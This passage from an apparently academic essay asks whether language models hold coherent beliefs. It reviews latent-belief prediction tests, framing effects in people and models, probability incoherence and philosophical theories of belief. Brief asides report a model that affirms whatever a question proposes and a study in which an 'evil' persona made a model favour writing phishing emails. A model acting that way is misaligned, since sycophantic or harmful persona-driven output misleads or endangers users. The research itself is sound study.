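Both logarithms are of odds, so the formula ties the odds that the model acts to the odds it gives the event. The number β is always positive, so a higher belief always makes action more likely, and a larger β makes the switch from one choice to the other more abrupt. The number α makes the model more or less ready to act on that prompt. The decision threshold is the belief at which P is one half:

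z = 1 / (1 + e^(α/β)).

The researchers require z to equal the average probability the model would state for the case, so that z stays on the scale of ordinary probabilities.

They fit α and β for each prompt on most of the cases and set a fifth aside for testing. For each test case, they infer z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. They do this in both directions, predicting all 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers and the likelihood answers from the decisions. If the answers have no common source, these predictions should fail.

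### One belief, three decisions

Suppose a model has a latent belief of 25% that a patient has kidney disease, and the stated cut-off, the penalties for errors and the bet all imply a threshold of 20%. A risk-neutral agent that followed the instructions would act every time.

Now suppose the model really has a different threshold for each wording. With invented thresholds and β = 3, the formula gives:

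| Wording | Threshold the prompt implies | Threshold the model applies | Chance that it acts at a belief of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cut-off | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Cost of errors | 20% | 15% | 87% |
| Bet | 20% | 40% | 11% |

For the bet, a belief of 25% means odds of 1/3, and a threshold of 40% means odds of 2/3. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/2. Raising this to the power of β gives odds of 1/8 that the model accepts, or a probability of 11%.

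This model will usually recommend screening the patient and decline the bet. Its choices all follow from the same 25%, and someone who had worked out its thresholds could predict them, even though those two answers alone seem to show no fixed view of the patient. The prediction would fail if the *order* of the patients changed with the wording, so that the model was readier to screen Ann than Bob but readier to bet on Bob than on Ann. No single belief about each patient could explain that, whatever the thresholds were.

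### What the strongest and weakest models did

For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance of between about 0.8 and 0.95. A concordance of 0.9 means, for example, that if the model recommended screening for one patient and not for another, the prediction gives the first patient the higher chance of screening nine times out of ten. Guessing would give 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. Less capable models did much worse, and performance broadly followed the models' general ability, as ranked by the company Artificial Analysis.

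One latent number per case seems to be enough, since the predictions hardly improved when Smolin and Wilder allowed two or replaced the formula with a more flexible curve. The capable models' decisions also contained little information about the true outcome beyond what was in the latent belief. Yamin and colleagues set the same condition for a stated probability, as the first of two.

For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured as the margin above guessing. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. For weak models, it was a much poorer predictor.

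Concordance depends only on order, however, so a model could score perfectly while accepting bets only above 60% when the correct threshold is 33.3%. The main test also fits a separate α and β for each prompt, so the model in the invented example could do well on it, and a good score doesn't rule out framing effects.

Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter version, in which all the wordings share one α and one β:

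ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × [ln(z / (1 − z)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ))].

Here τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. The researchers fitted this formula to two of the wordings and used it to predict decisions under the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and then did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions put decisions in nearly perfect order and still accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than in the main test.

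Smolin and Wilder plot the estimated thresholds for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's thresholds were the closest to those in the prompts and were largely free of framing effects. The weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. But their readiness to act rose with the latent belief under every wording. So a weak model may roughly rank cases by likelihood without reliably using that ranking to make the right decision.

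This is some of the best evidence that strong models treat equivalent decisions alike, but it covers only one kind of rewording. The 12 prompts include the threshold or the numbers needed to calculate it, and all 16 include an instruction to reason before answering. A capable model can write down a probability, work out the threshold and compare the two. Most of Zhang and colleagues' advice scenarios have no such threshold to calculate, and neither does the disease problem, whose two programs are equally good on average.

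### How much depends on the line of reasoning

These tests assign one latent belief to each model and case, but each answer comes from a separate instance that has written its own reasoning. To find out how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. They collected five pieces of reasoning for every case, without requiring a number at the end, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece.

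If one line of reasoning about a patient always led to answers near 20% and another to answers near 40%, nearly all the variation in answers would depend on which reasoning the model wrote. None of the variation would depend on the reasoning if every line of reasoning led to the same mixture of answers. When measured, the share that depended on the reasoning was typically about half. The rest appeared among answers that followed identical reasoning.

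The researchers also predicted a model's decisions from probabilities it had stated after different reasoning about the same case. These predictions were still better than guessing, so instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. Predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when the stated probability and the decision followed the same reasoning.

Such differences between instances may account for part of the mismatch in experiments that ask for a probability and a decision in separate context windows. An experimenter could check this by having the model reason once, then asking for the probability and the decision in separate copies of that conversation. But the result comes from only two models, neither among the strongest, and the share of the mismatch explained this way might be quite different for a model that reaches the same conclusion nearly every time.

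### Limits of the latent-belief test

Each event in these tests either happens or doesn't, and the prompts ask about only one of the two outcomes. For example, they never ask how likely the patient is to be healthy. A model could therefore do well even if it gave 60% to disease in one conversation and 60% to health in another, although it would fail the simplest of Andrews and Sarkar's tests. The thresholds are also all 33.3% or lower, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would act correctly when they should wait until they are nearly certain.

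The sample includes few of the strongest models and no Claude or Gemini model. The claim that framing effects largely disappear in the strongest models relies heavily on two versions of GPT-5.6. Smolin and Wilder also kept only the cases for which a program could read all 16 of a model's answers. This made little difference for most models, but it removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If those were the cases it handled worst, its results are somewhat better than they should be.

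The test's only standard is prediction. A hospital's risk calculator with a fixed cut-off would pass easily, because its decisions all follow from one number. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Still, the formula is simple enough that the number behaves in some ways as a belief should. It rises and falls with the model's stated probabilities, shifts every decision in the expected direction, and helps predict choices in domains the researchers left out of the fitting.

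Each case in the main test is also a single decision, based on a full description of the evidence. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested something closer to holding a thought over time. They gave a model ten numbers, or ten things such as animals, and told it to pick one secretly and answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had picked.

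GPT-4o changed its pick in 43% of turns when picking numbers and 23% when picking other things, and it changed at least once in every game. The evaluating model still found no contradictions in the yes-or-no answers GPT-4o gave during the game. Nearly all the other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, also changed their pick in almost every game, and letting them reason did not reliably help.

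GPT-4o may never have picked anything. If a model doesn't write its choice down, it can later only produce an item that fits the answers so far. Luo and colleagues report that the drift occurs unless the chosen item is in the model's context. A belief about a patient is easier to keep stable, because the model can work it out again from the profile each time. In a long task, an agent that doesn't record a conclusion may have no such evidence to return to, and it could act on a different conclusion a few steps later without contradicting anything it has written.

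## Whether people show the same pattern

People fail many of these tests too. The idea that models learned their contradictions from human writing needs separate evidence that people and models both contradict themselves, that they err in the same direction, and that they err for the same reason. Matching errors don't establish a shared reason, since two students may give the same wrong answer in an exam because they share a misunderstanding or because one copied from the other.

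### How much wording moves people

Rewording the disease problem still changes people's choices, though less than it first did. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved cut support for the sure option by 50 percentage points. Later estimates of the effect are about half that.

Psychologists often measure such effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. A d of 0.6 is roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) reports that his 1998 meta-analysis of about 30,000 people found a d of 0.31. In 2018, he and a colleague extended it, corrected for journals' preference for clear results, and got 0.52. Such corrections usually shrink an effect, so Kühberger takes the increase as a sign that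 selective publication isn't inflating this one. In *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, Piñon and Gambara found a d of 0.44 for risky choices in studies from 1997 to 2003.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues avoided selective publication by reporting every sample they collected. In this project, known as Many Labs, 6,271 people in 36 samples answered the disease problem. The effect size was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment, and the effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples. It was about the same size online and in the laboratory, and in the United States and elsewhere.

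Kühberger reports a 1999 meta-analysis of problems like the disease one, in which 63% of people chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a gap of 22 points. Without information cards, the six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study had gaps of 27 to 79 points, so all of them were more sensitive to the wording than people typically are.

Fuller descriptions can weaken the framing effect. Kühberger cites a 2001 experiment in which the effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both the 200 people saved and the 400 who would die. We would expect this if people had been reading "200" as "at least 200". But in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) compared nine gain descriptions with nine loss descriptions and still found a considerable effect across the 81 pairs. Some pairs amplified it, while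 others removed or reversed it.

In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 people. The wording still affected the choices of the 477 people whose options spelled out both the good and the bad outcomes, so missing information explains only part of the human effect. It doesn't explain all of the models' behaviour either, since GPT-4o-mini usually read a card stating the safe option's losses and still changed its answer.

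Wording affects people's moral judgements by a similar amount. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect size of d = 0.50 when different people saw each version. They also found signs of selective publication.

People can also contradict themselves by saying "no". Klein and colleagues describe a 1941 survey in which 62% of Americans said their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% of another group said it should forbid them. Some people would apparently have answered "no" to both questions. This may be because "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", rather than because people generally lean towards "no". Cheung and colleagues found no such general lean in people's answers to moral dilemmas, but did find one in most of the models they tested.

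### What people say and what they do

LaPiere's *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) is the classic study of whether people act as they say they will. LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and other businesses they visited turned them away. He later wrote to ask whether the same businesses would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple. Experiments on language models have a similar problem when one instance of a model states a value and another makes the choice.

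Later research found that people's words predict their actions imperfectly. Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. A medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. List and Gallet (2001) compared hypothetical with actual payments in 29 studies, and found that on average people overstated the value they placed on things by a factor of about three.

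Moral choices can differ even more. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant £20 to spend over 20 rounds. In each round, the participant could pay £1 to spare a stranger an electric shock, or pay less to weaken it. The participants met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock, and watched what they believed was live video of the shocks. They could keep any money left over, which a random multiplier could raise to as much as £200.

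The 20 people who did this kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people only read a short description and said what they would do. Their answers averaged £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep any money. When the researchers asked 88 others to predict the result, 74% expected people to keep less when the stakes were real.

Another part of the experiment suggests that the real money does not explain this. Fifteen people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and went through all 20 rounds with imaginary money and shocks. They kept about as much as the people with real stakes. In the other hypothetical versions, people kept more when the situation was more detailed. The short description also asked only whether they would spend the £20 or keep it, while the full task let people give up a little at a time.

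Gu and colleagues tested models on scenarios that, like the short description, take a sentence or two and offer a couple of possible answers. An agent's task may run for many steps and involve many small decisions. If people's choices change this much when the setting becomes more detailed, a similar change in a model wouldn't by itself show that its stated values were insincere.

Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether a person's stated views predict that same person's action. This is closer to Mahajan and colleagues' comparison of a model's abstract ranking with its choices in dilemmas. Students first rated possible actions in ten written dilemmas about harming one person to save several. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw a machine wired to two cages of mice. The experimenter said that it would give five mice a very painful shock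 in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to a single mouse instead. (The machine never actually delivered a shock.)

Sixteen percent of the students left the button alone, compared with 34% of 83 other students who only imagined the situation. The earlier ratings predicted the imagined choices but not the real ones. Support for harming one person to save several was associated with 2.14 times the odds of pressing the button in the imagined version and 1.35 times the odds in the real one, though the second figure could easily be due to chance.

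Stated views may still be connected with real choices. The published statistics imply that the true factor in the real version could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes 2.14. Bostyn et al. calculate that their data favour no connection over the alternative they tested by a ratio of 5.6, but so few students refused to press the button that a moderate connection would have been hard to detect. Bialek (2019) also disputes the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about behaviour. Students whose ratings showed more willingness to harm one to save several did report less doubt and discomfort afterwards.

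According to the review *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours*, people's hypothetical answers also match their real decisions better when they are asked what they would do themselves, not what someone else should do. Language models are often asked to recommend something to a user, so even a model that behaved exactly like a person might give advice that differs from its own actions.

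### Probabilities that do not add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a more specific resemblance between models and people. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all released in 2023. The models had to reply with a single number, so they could not reason first. They were asked about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. For each pair, the models gave the probability of each event, of both, of one without the other, and of at least one.

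Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight sums, each of which is zero if the answers are coherent. Three of them are:

- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)
- P(A but not B) + P(B but not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B)

In people's answers, the top sum is close to zero on average. The middle sum, which has one more plus than minus, is above zero, and the bottom sum, which has two more, is about twice as high as the middle one. All four models followed this pattern. The larger models had smaller errors, but none was perfectly coherent.

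The Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement from 2020, explains the pattern as follows. To judge how likely rain is, a person brings to mind N cases and counts how many are rainy. Because a few cases are weak evidence, the person combines the count with a prior expectation centred on 50%. If p is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average judgement is

(N × p + β) / (N + 2β).

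With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8p + 0.1, as if the person had added one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day to the eight. Here are some invented probabilities:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 40% | 42% |
| Cold | 50% | 50% |
| Rain and cold | 20% | 26% |
| Rain but not cold | 20% | 26% |
| Cold but not rain | 30% | 34% |
| Rain or cold | 70% | 66% |

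The underlying probabilities are coherent. With the judgements, the top sum is 42 + 50 − 26 − 66 = 0, the middle one is 42 + 34 − 66 = 10, and the bottom one is 26 + 34 + 26 − 66 = 20. The prior adds the same 10 points to every judgement, which cancel only if the sum adds as many judgements as it subtracts.

The theory also predicts how much answers vary when someone repeats the question. The variance is N × p(1 − p) / (N + 2β)², which is highest at 50% and falls towards both ends, so a graph of variance against the average answer looks like an upside-down U. With the same N and β, the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points when p is 50% and about 8 when it is 10%. Zhu and Griffiths asked the models each question five times and found the same shape, as other researchers had in people. This isn't very strong evidence of a shared process, because answers that average close to 0% or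 100% have little room to vary, whatever process produces them.

A rival theory explains the human data without any prior, by assuming that people misread some of the cases they bring to mind. If they misread 10% of them, the average judgement is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is also 0.8p + 0.1, so the table would be exactly the same. Zhu and Griffiths accept that the models' answers fit both theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, which here would be the probability of the event.

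But an agent that starts with coherent beliefs about rain and cold, and updates them correctly by Bayesian inference, still has coherent beliefs afterwards. The contradictions come from using a separate prior centred on 50% for each question. Someone who starts by giving 50% to rain, 50% to cold without rain, and 50% to rain or cold is already incoherent, because the first two should add up to the third. The link between next-word prediction and Bayesian inference doesn't explain why a model would start this way. Any pull towards 50%, whatever its cause, would produce the same pattern in the sums.

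Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the pattern is inherent in models that predict one word after another. Results from newer models make this less likely. GPT-OSS-120B also writes one word fragment at a time, yet its answers to Andrews and Sarkar's questions were almost perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar's score measures the size of the contradictions but not their direction, so we can't tell from it whether the remaining errors are human-like. In their worked example, the probabilities of the two narrow ranges add up to less than the probability of the wide one, the opposite of the human pattern, but one example can't establish a trend.

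### Whether the errors run in the same direction

By contrast, *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) found that most of the mistakes models made on reasoning problems were unlike the ones people typically make. The study gave seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, problems that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. The models also often gave inconsistent answers to the same problem.

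Later work supports this only in part. Graham and colleagues found that current models are much more consistent when researchers repeat a question. Many of the remaining errors resemble human ones. The models Chandramouli and Gernand tested gambled more when choices were worded as losses, as people do, and those Cheung and colleagues tested favoured inaction even more than people did. But most of Cheung and colleagues' models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. Ge and colleagues' reasoning models also differed from people by almost always choosing the option with the higher average payoff.

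The type of problem may explain some of the disagreement. There are many ways to get a reasoning puzzle wrong, so a model that makes mistakes at random will seldom make the typical human one. In a framing experiment, loss wording can only make a model more or less cautious, so a bias unrelated to human psychology would have about an even chance of matching the human direction. All six of Chandramouli and Gernand's models matched it, which is unlikely to be luck, but they probably learned from much of the same text, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence.

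### Whether the errors have the same cause

Psychologists have not settled why people are sensitive to framing. Prospect theory is the leading explanation, but others involve emotion or what the wording communicates. Kühberger describes a 2023 study that compared four explanations and found that most people's choices fitted a mixture of them. He also argues that framing effects show how well human judgement adapts to circumstances, and are not simply a sign of irrationality. Because the cause in people is still disputed, finding the same bias in a model can't establish that it has the same cause.

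Better evidence would come from changing the experiment and seeing whether people and models respond alike. So far, some of their responses differ. In Ge and colleagues' study, replacing the stated odds with a history of past payoffs had opposite effects on the people and the commercial models. Mathematical skill also seems to affect people and models differently. Kühberger reports that people's numeracy has little influence on framing effects, whereas training in mathematics made a large difference to Ge and colleagues' models. The comparison isn't exact, because arithmetic can determine the better option in Ge and colleagues' gambles but not in the disease problem.

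A model may also give the same answers as people without reaching them by the same process. Kühberger points out that the great majority of studies of the disease problem use the number 600, so a model trained on the research literature was probably trained on hundreds of examples of the problem. This could instead lead the model to give the same answer to both versions, if it has learned that they are equivalent.

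Human participants may also know the research, but this is easier to check in people than in models. When FeldmanHall and colleagues asked the 20 people with real stakes in their experiment, six had heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, which used fake electric shocks. The researchers found no clear connection between knowing about that study and how much money people kept. A developer could search a model's training data for mentions of an experiment, but outside researchers usually can't.

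One approach is to remove words that might trigger a learned response. *Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that replacing bias-inducing words in a prompt with meaningless strings improved models' logical reasoning. This suggests that the words contribute to some errors. The result doesn't show whether the models had learned general human associations with those words or remembered particular problems.

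### What changes when the participant is a model

Experimenters usually show each person only one version of a framing problem, because someone who sees both may notice that both describe the same choice. If 63% of one group chooses the sure option and 41% of another does, at least 22% of people would have chosen differently given the other version, but nobody knows which ones. An experimenter can give a model both versions in separate conversations and measure a single system's inconsistency directly.

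However, a hundred answers from GPT-4.1 are more like a hundred answers from one forgetful person than answers from a hundred people. Chandramouli and Gernand collected thousands of choices, enough to measure each model precisely, but they have a sample of only six models from which to draw conclusions about language models in general.

The lack of money at stake matters less for framing than for bets, because the original disease problem was imaginary for people too. The health-services review notes that framing effects may be larger in hypothetical decisions than in real ones. If so, the usual figures for people overstate how much wording affects them in everyday life. Pal and colleagues' betting results, however, are not directly comparable with those of people who bet for cash.

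A fairer comparison would give people and models the same unfamiliar problems in the same format. Kühberger describes a 2022 experiment that could be a template. It varied what was at risk (lives, money, animals or crops), the amount, the probabilities and the order of the options. The human framing effect persisted through almost all of these changes and averaged about 26 points. Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios all kept the number 600 from the textbook problem. If a model's framing effect disappeared when the numbers and setting no longer resembled that problem, that would suggest the model had learned the answers to a famous experiment rather than a general human tendency.

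## Does incoherence rule out treating a model as a rational agent?

People who answer the two versions of the disease problem differently still have beliefs, so one contradiction can hardly show that a language model has none. But a sceptic can build a stronger argument from the experiments:

1. A system has beliefs only if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent.
2. Language models decide equivalent choices differently when the wording changes, and they act against probabilities and values they have stated.
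3. We can't predict the behaviour of such a system well by treating it as a rational agent.
4. So language models have no beliefs.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. The second is true of some models but much less true of others. GPT-4o-mini usually changed its advice when Zhang and colleagues reworded a risk, while Smolin and Wilder found few framing effects in the decisions GPT-5.6 Terra made after writing out its reasoning. A sceptic would therefore have to make the argument one model at a time. Whether the argument succeeds for any model depends on how rational something must be to have beliefs.

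### How much rationality interpretationism requires

The first step comes from the interpretationism of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how we could make sense of a person if we had only their behaviour and words to go on. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that Davidson thought we must begin by assuming that most of the person's beliefs are true. With a speaker of an unknown language, we would start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to harder ones, such as monetary policy. Davidson also thought that the beliefs must form a largely coherent system, so a supposed belief that didn't fit with the others would not really be a belief.

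Daniel Dennett's version seems to require less. As Wilder describes it, an entity has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by modelling it as an agent that is at least somewhat rational and believes what it ought to, given its purposes, information and capabilities.

Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply the idea to ChatGPT. By their definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote, we are right to attribute beliefs and desires to a system exactly when we can predict its behavior well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. The system only has to resemble a rational agent closely enough for these predictions to work. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, add that on this approach the beliefs and desires should be coherent and relatively simple, and the predictions accurate, powerful and tractable.

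Suppose a model accepts 40 of 100 bets. Someone who guesses that it always declines will be right 60 times. Someone who assumes it has one belief about each event and one fixed threshold for accepting bets might be right 90 times. An interpreter could account for all 100 answers by inventing new beliefs and desires for every bet, but only after seeing the answers, and could not predict the next one. The account that gets 90 right gives the best reason to attribute beliefs to the model, because it predicts answers to new bets and does better than a guess that mentions no beliefs.

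None of these philosophers requires perfect coherence, so even if Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors can't be ideally rational succeeded, they could still have beliefs. But none of the definitions gives a cut-off for how much incoherence is too much. The third step of the sceptical argument is false if a single contradiction is supposed to be enough, but it may be true of a system that contradicts itself often.

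### The reply that people are incoherent too

Smolin and Wilder point out that people show all the kinds of contradiction that researchers have found in models. They suggest that people's beliefs are fuzzy, and that people translate them imperfectly into exact numbers or actions. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise say that people are not perfectly coherent but are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful.

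Some incoherence must be compatible with belief, because most people are somewhat incoherent and it would be absurd to say they have no beliefs. But this doesn't show that a system can have beliefs however incoherent it is. The comparison with people may be a fair defense of the ordinary chat models in Graham and colleagues' experiment, which seldom contradicted themselves, but not of the insecure-code model, since we would worry about a person who gave five incompatible identities in an afternoon.

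Whether a model can be treated as a rational agent depends on the kind of incoherence as well as the amount. Most people become more willing to gamble when a problem mentions deaths, and so did the models in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment when the models had no information cards. An interpreter who knows about this tendency can predict the answers both with and without the mention of deaths. The tendency complicates the link between belief and action, but it doesn't remove the belief. An interpreter can't learn any such tendency from answers that follow no pattern.

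People who contradict themselves also behave sensibly most of the time. Someone who gives contradictory answers to a question about a disease will still look for her keys where she thinks she left them and take an umbrella when she expects rain. Because thousands of her actions fit her beliefs in this way, a few strange answers in a psychology experiment don't make us doubt that she has beliefs.

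It is less clear that models have a similar background. Herrmann and Levinstein argued in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, since they only produced text and did no long-term planning. Agents with tools now provide much more evidence. If an agent says a bug is on a certain line of a file, then opens the file and edits that line, its actions match what it said. The framing and betting experiments mostly leave out such ordinary successes because their designers chose problems likely to expose contradictions, so their failure rates don't measure how incoherent a model is overall. If an agent regularly named the right file and then searched a different one, that would support the sceptic much more than a badly placed bet does.

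### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions that several philosophical theories set for representing the world. But a system with such representations might still behave in a way that is too disorganised for it to count as having beliefs and desires.

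Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside. Their main example is a probe, a separate program that reads part of a model's internal activity while the model processes a sentence and works out whether the model treats the sentence as true. They propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should be right about settled facts that the model has had every chance to learn. In 2023, other researchers built probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.
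- **Coherence.** The representation should give equivalent sentences the same value, respect logic and probability at least roughly, and cover combinations such as "A and B". This isn't enough alone, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the representation should work across subjects. A 2023 study found weak evidence against this, since the pattern that marked true sentences about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences.
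- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. An experimenter can test this by altering the representation. If a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, and switches to a newspaper when the experimenter makes it represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it was probably using that representation.

A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Incoherence therefore counts against calling a representation a belief but does not rule it out. Contradictions in a model's output are only indirect evidence about its representations. A model might represent a patient's risk consistently but fail to use that representation when working out a bet. The failed probes are also ambiguous evidence, since their poor results with "not" could mean that the model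 has no stable representation of truth or that the probes had picked up something else.

An experimenter could combine this approach with the betting tests by altering the representation and asking for both a probability and a bet. If both changed, they would appear to share a source. If only the stated probability changed, the representation would affect what the model says about the risk but not what it does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* also argues for using behavioural evidence when interpreting a model's internals.

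### Sceptics, defenders and predictive summaries

Murray Shanahan warns against careless talk of belief, especially about the bare model, which only assigns probabilities to possible next words, as opposed to a chatbot or other system built around it. Herrmann and Levinstein quote his claim that the bare model doesn't really know anything, because sequence prediction is fundamentally all it does. They reply that he confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This reply shows only that a next-word predictor could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to lack suitable representations.

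Vincent Zhang and Daniel Stoljar's sceptical argument bears more directly on coherence. In *Why ChatGPT Doesn’t Think*, they argue that systems like ChatGPT cannot think, because thinking requires rational responses to evidence. The experiments on updating suggest that models differ in how rationally they respond to evidence. In Filbry and colleagues' protein task, for example, the newer models updated almost perfectly once they could reason. A sceptic might reply that applying Bayes' theorem to numbers in a prompt is very different from responding to evidence about the world.

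Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) take the opposite side. Beckmann and Butlin list them among the philosophers who conclude that models really have beliefs and desires because attributing these states helps explain what models do. Cappelen and Dever also answer objections that models lack bodies, justification for what they say, or feelings of pleasure. Contradictory answers about invented gambles weaken this argument only to a limited extent. If the best explanation of a successful repair is that the model believed the bug was in a certain function, we still need that explanation after the model mishandles the disease problem.

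A more modest view treats belief as a useful summary for predicting behaviour and leaves open whether anything in the model is actually a belief. Smolin and Wilder defend their results in these terms. David Chalmers uses different terms. In his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes chatbots as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

Goldstein thinks this is too cautious. In a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr, he argues that tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of geology, and nobody calls them "as if" plates. Beliefs likewise exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, even if nothing inside the system has a matching structure. The blogger replies that we normally infer that plates are real causes of what we observe, but that it is less obvious that a belief could be a real cause if no internal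 state corresponds to it.

Experiments can help with some of these disagreements:

| Position | A result that would support it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models have beliefs because beliefs predict their actions | One set of beliefs predicts decisions of a kind the researchers have not yet observed | A simple habit, such as choosing the first option, predicts them equally well |
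| Models have beliefs if their internal representations meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards | Altering one representation changes statements and actions together, on many subjects | Researchers need a different probe for every subject, or altering the representation changes nothing |
| Talk of belief misdescribes a next-word predictor (Shanahan) | A model's judgements follow familiar phrases even when the evidence points the other way | A model tracks the truth when the familiar phrase is false, and uses it in unfamiliar tasks |
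| Models are genuine cognitive agents (Cappelen and Dever) | Models keep answering, planning and correcting themselves sensibly in new situations | Their apparent answers depend mostly on things unrelated to the question |

Someone who treats belief as a predictive summary would accept the same evidence as Goldstein and Lederman, so the top row covers both views. The two views differ on whether a successful prediction makes the belief real, and further predictions would not settle that question.

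Smolin and Wilder's predictions for new framings and subjects fit the top row of the table for the most capable models they tested. Huang's finding that GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, tended to affirm whatever a question proposed counts against the bottom row. But the model still answered many questions on their merits.

### Which entity holds the belief

So far this discussion has assumed that "the model" is the thing that has or lacks beliefs. But the same weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, and it isn't obvious that these conversations all involve the same believer.

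Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates. Chalmers argues that the weights alone are a poor candidate because they don't change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware isn't much better, since a data centre in New York may handle one step of a conversation and one in Texas the next, and a single chip may process several conversations together. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the instance to both.

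The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a model also draws on its own earlier processing. It computes and stores internal signals for each word fragment it reads or writes, and later steps retrieve the relevant ones. When Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the 101st fragment, it can draw on 64,000 links to the 100 earlier fragments (8 × 80 × 100).

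These signals can include something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line, and the line ended with that word.

Separate conversations do not share such a plan. Two instances have the same weights, but neither has access to what the other has worked out about a patient. Suppose two doctors who trained together read the same chart. One puts the risk of disease at 40%, while the other puts it at 10% and decides against a test. Their disagreement is a problem for the hospital, but neither doctor has contradicted herself. Similarly, in many experiments that ask one instance for a probability and another for a decision, the two answers could conflict without either instance contradicting itself.

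A persona, the character a model adopts in a conversation, is another candidate. Anthropic describes the first phase of training as learning to predict many kinds of documents, and Beckmann and Butlin explain that imitating a suitable character is an effective way to predict them. Later training makes the helpful assistant the model's usual character. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to personality traits, and changing the activity along these directions changes the model's behaviour in almost all contexts.

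Even what a model likes and what it treats as true may depend on its persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study that found an internal signal for how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model had an "evil" persona, the signal became strong for phishing. Another 2026 study found that a signal for whether a claim is true also depends on the persona. If likes and beliefs change with the persona, two conflicting answers might come from two characters that are each fairly consistent.

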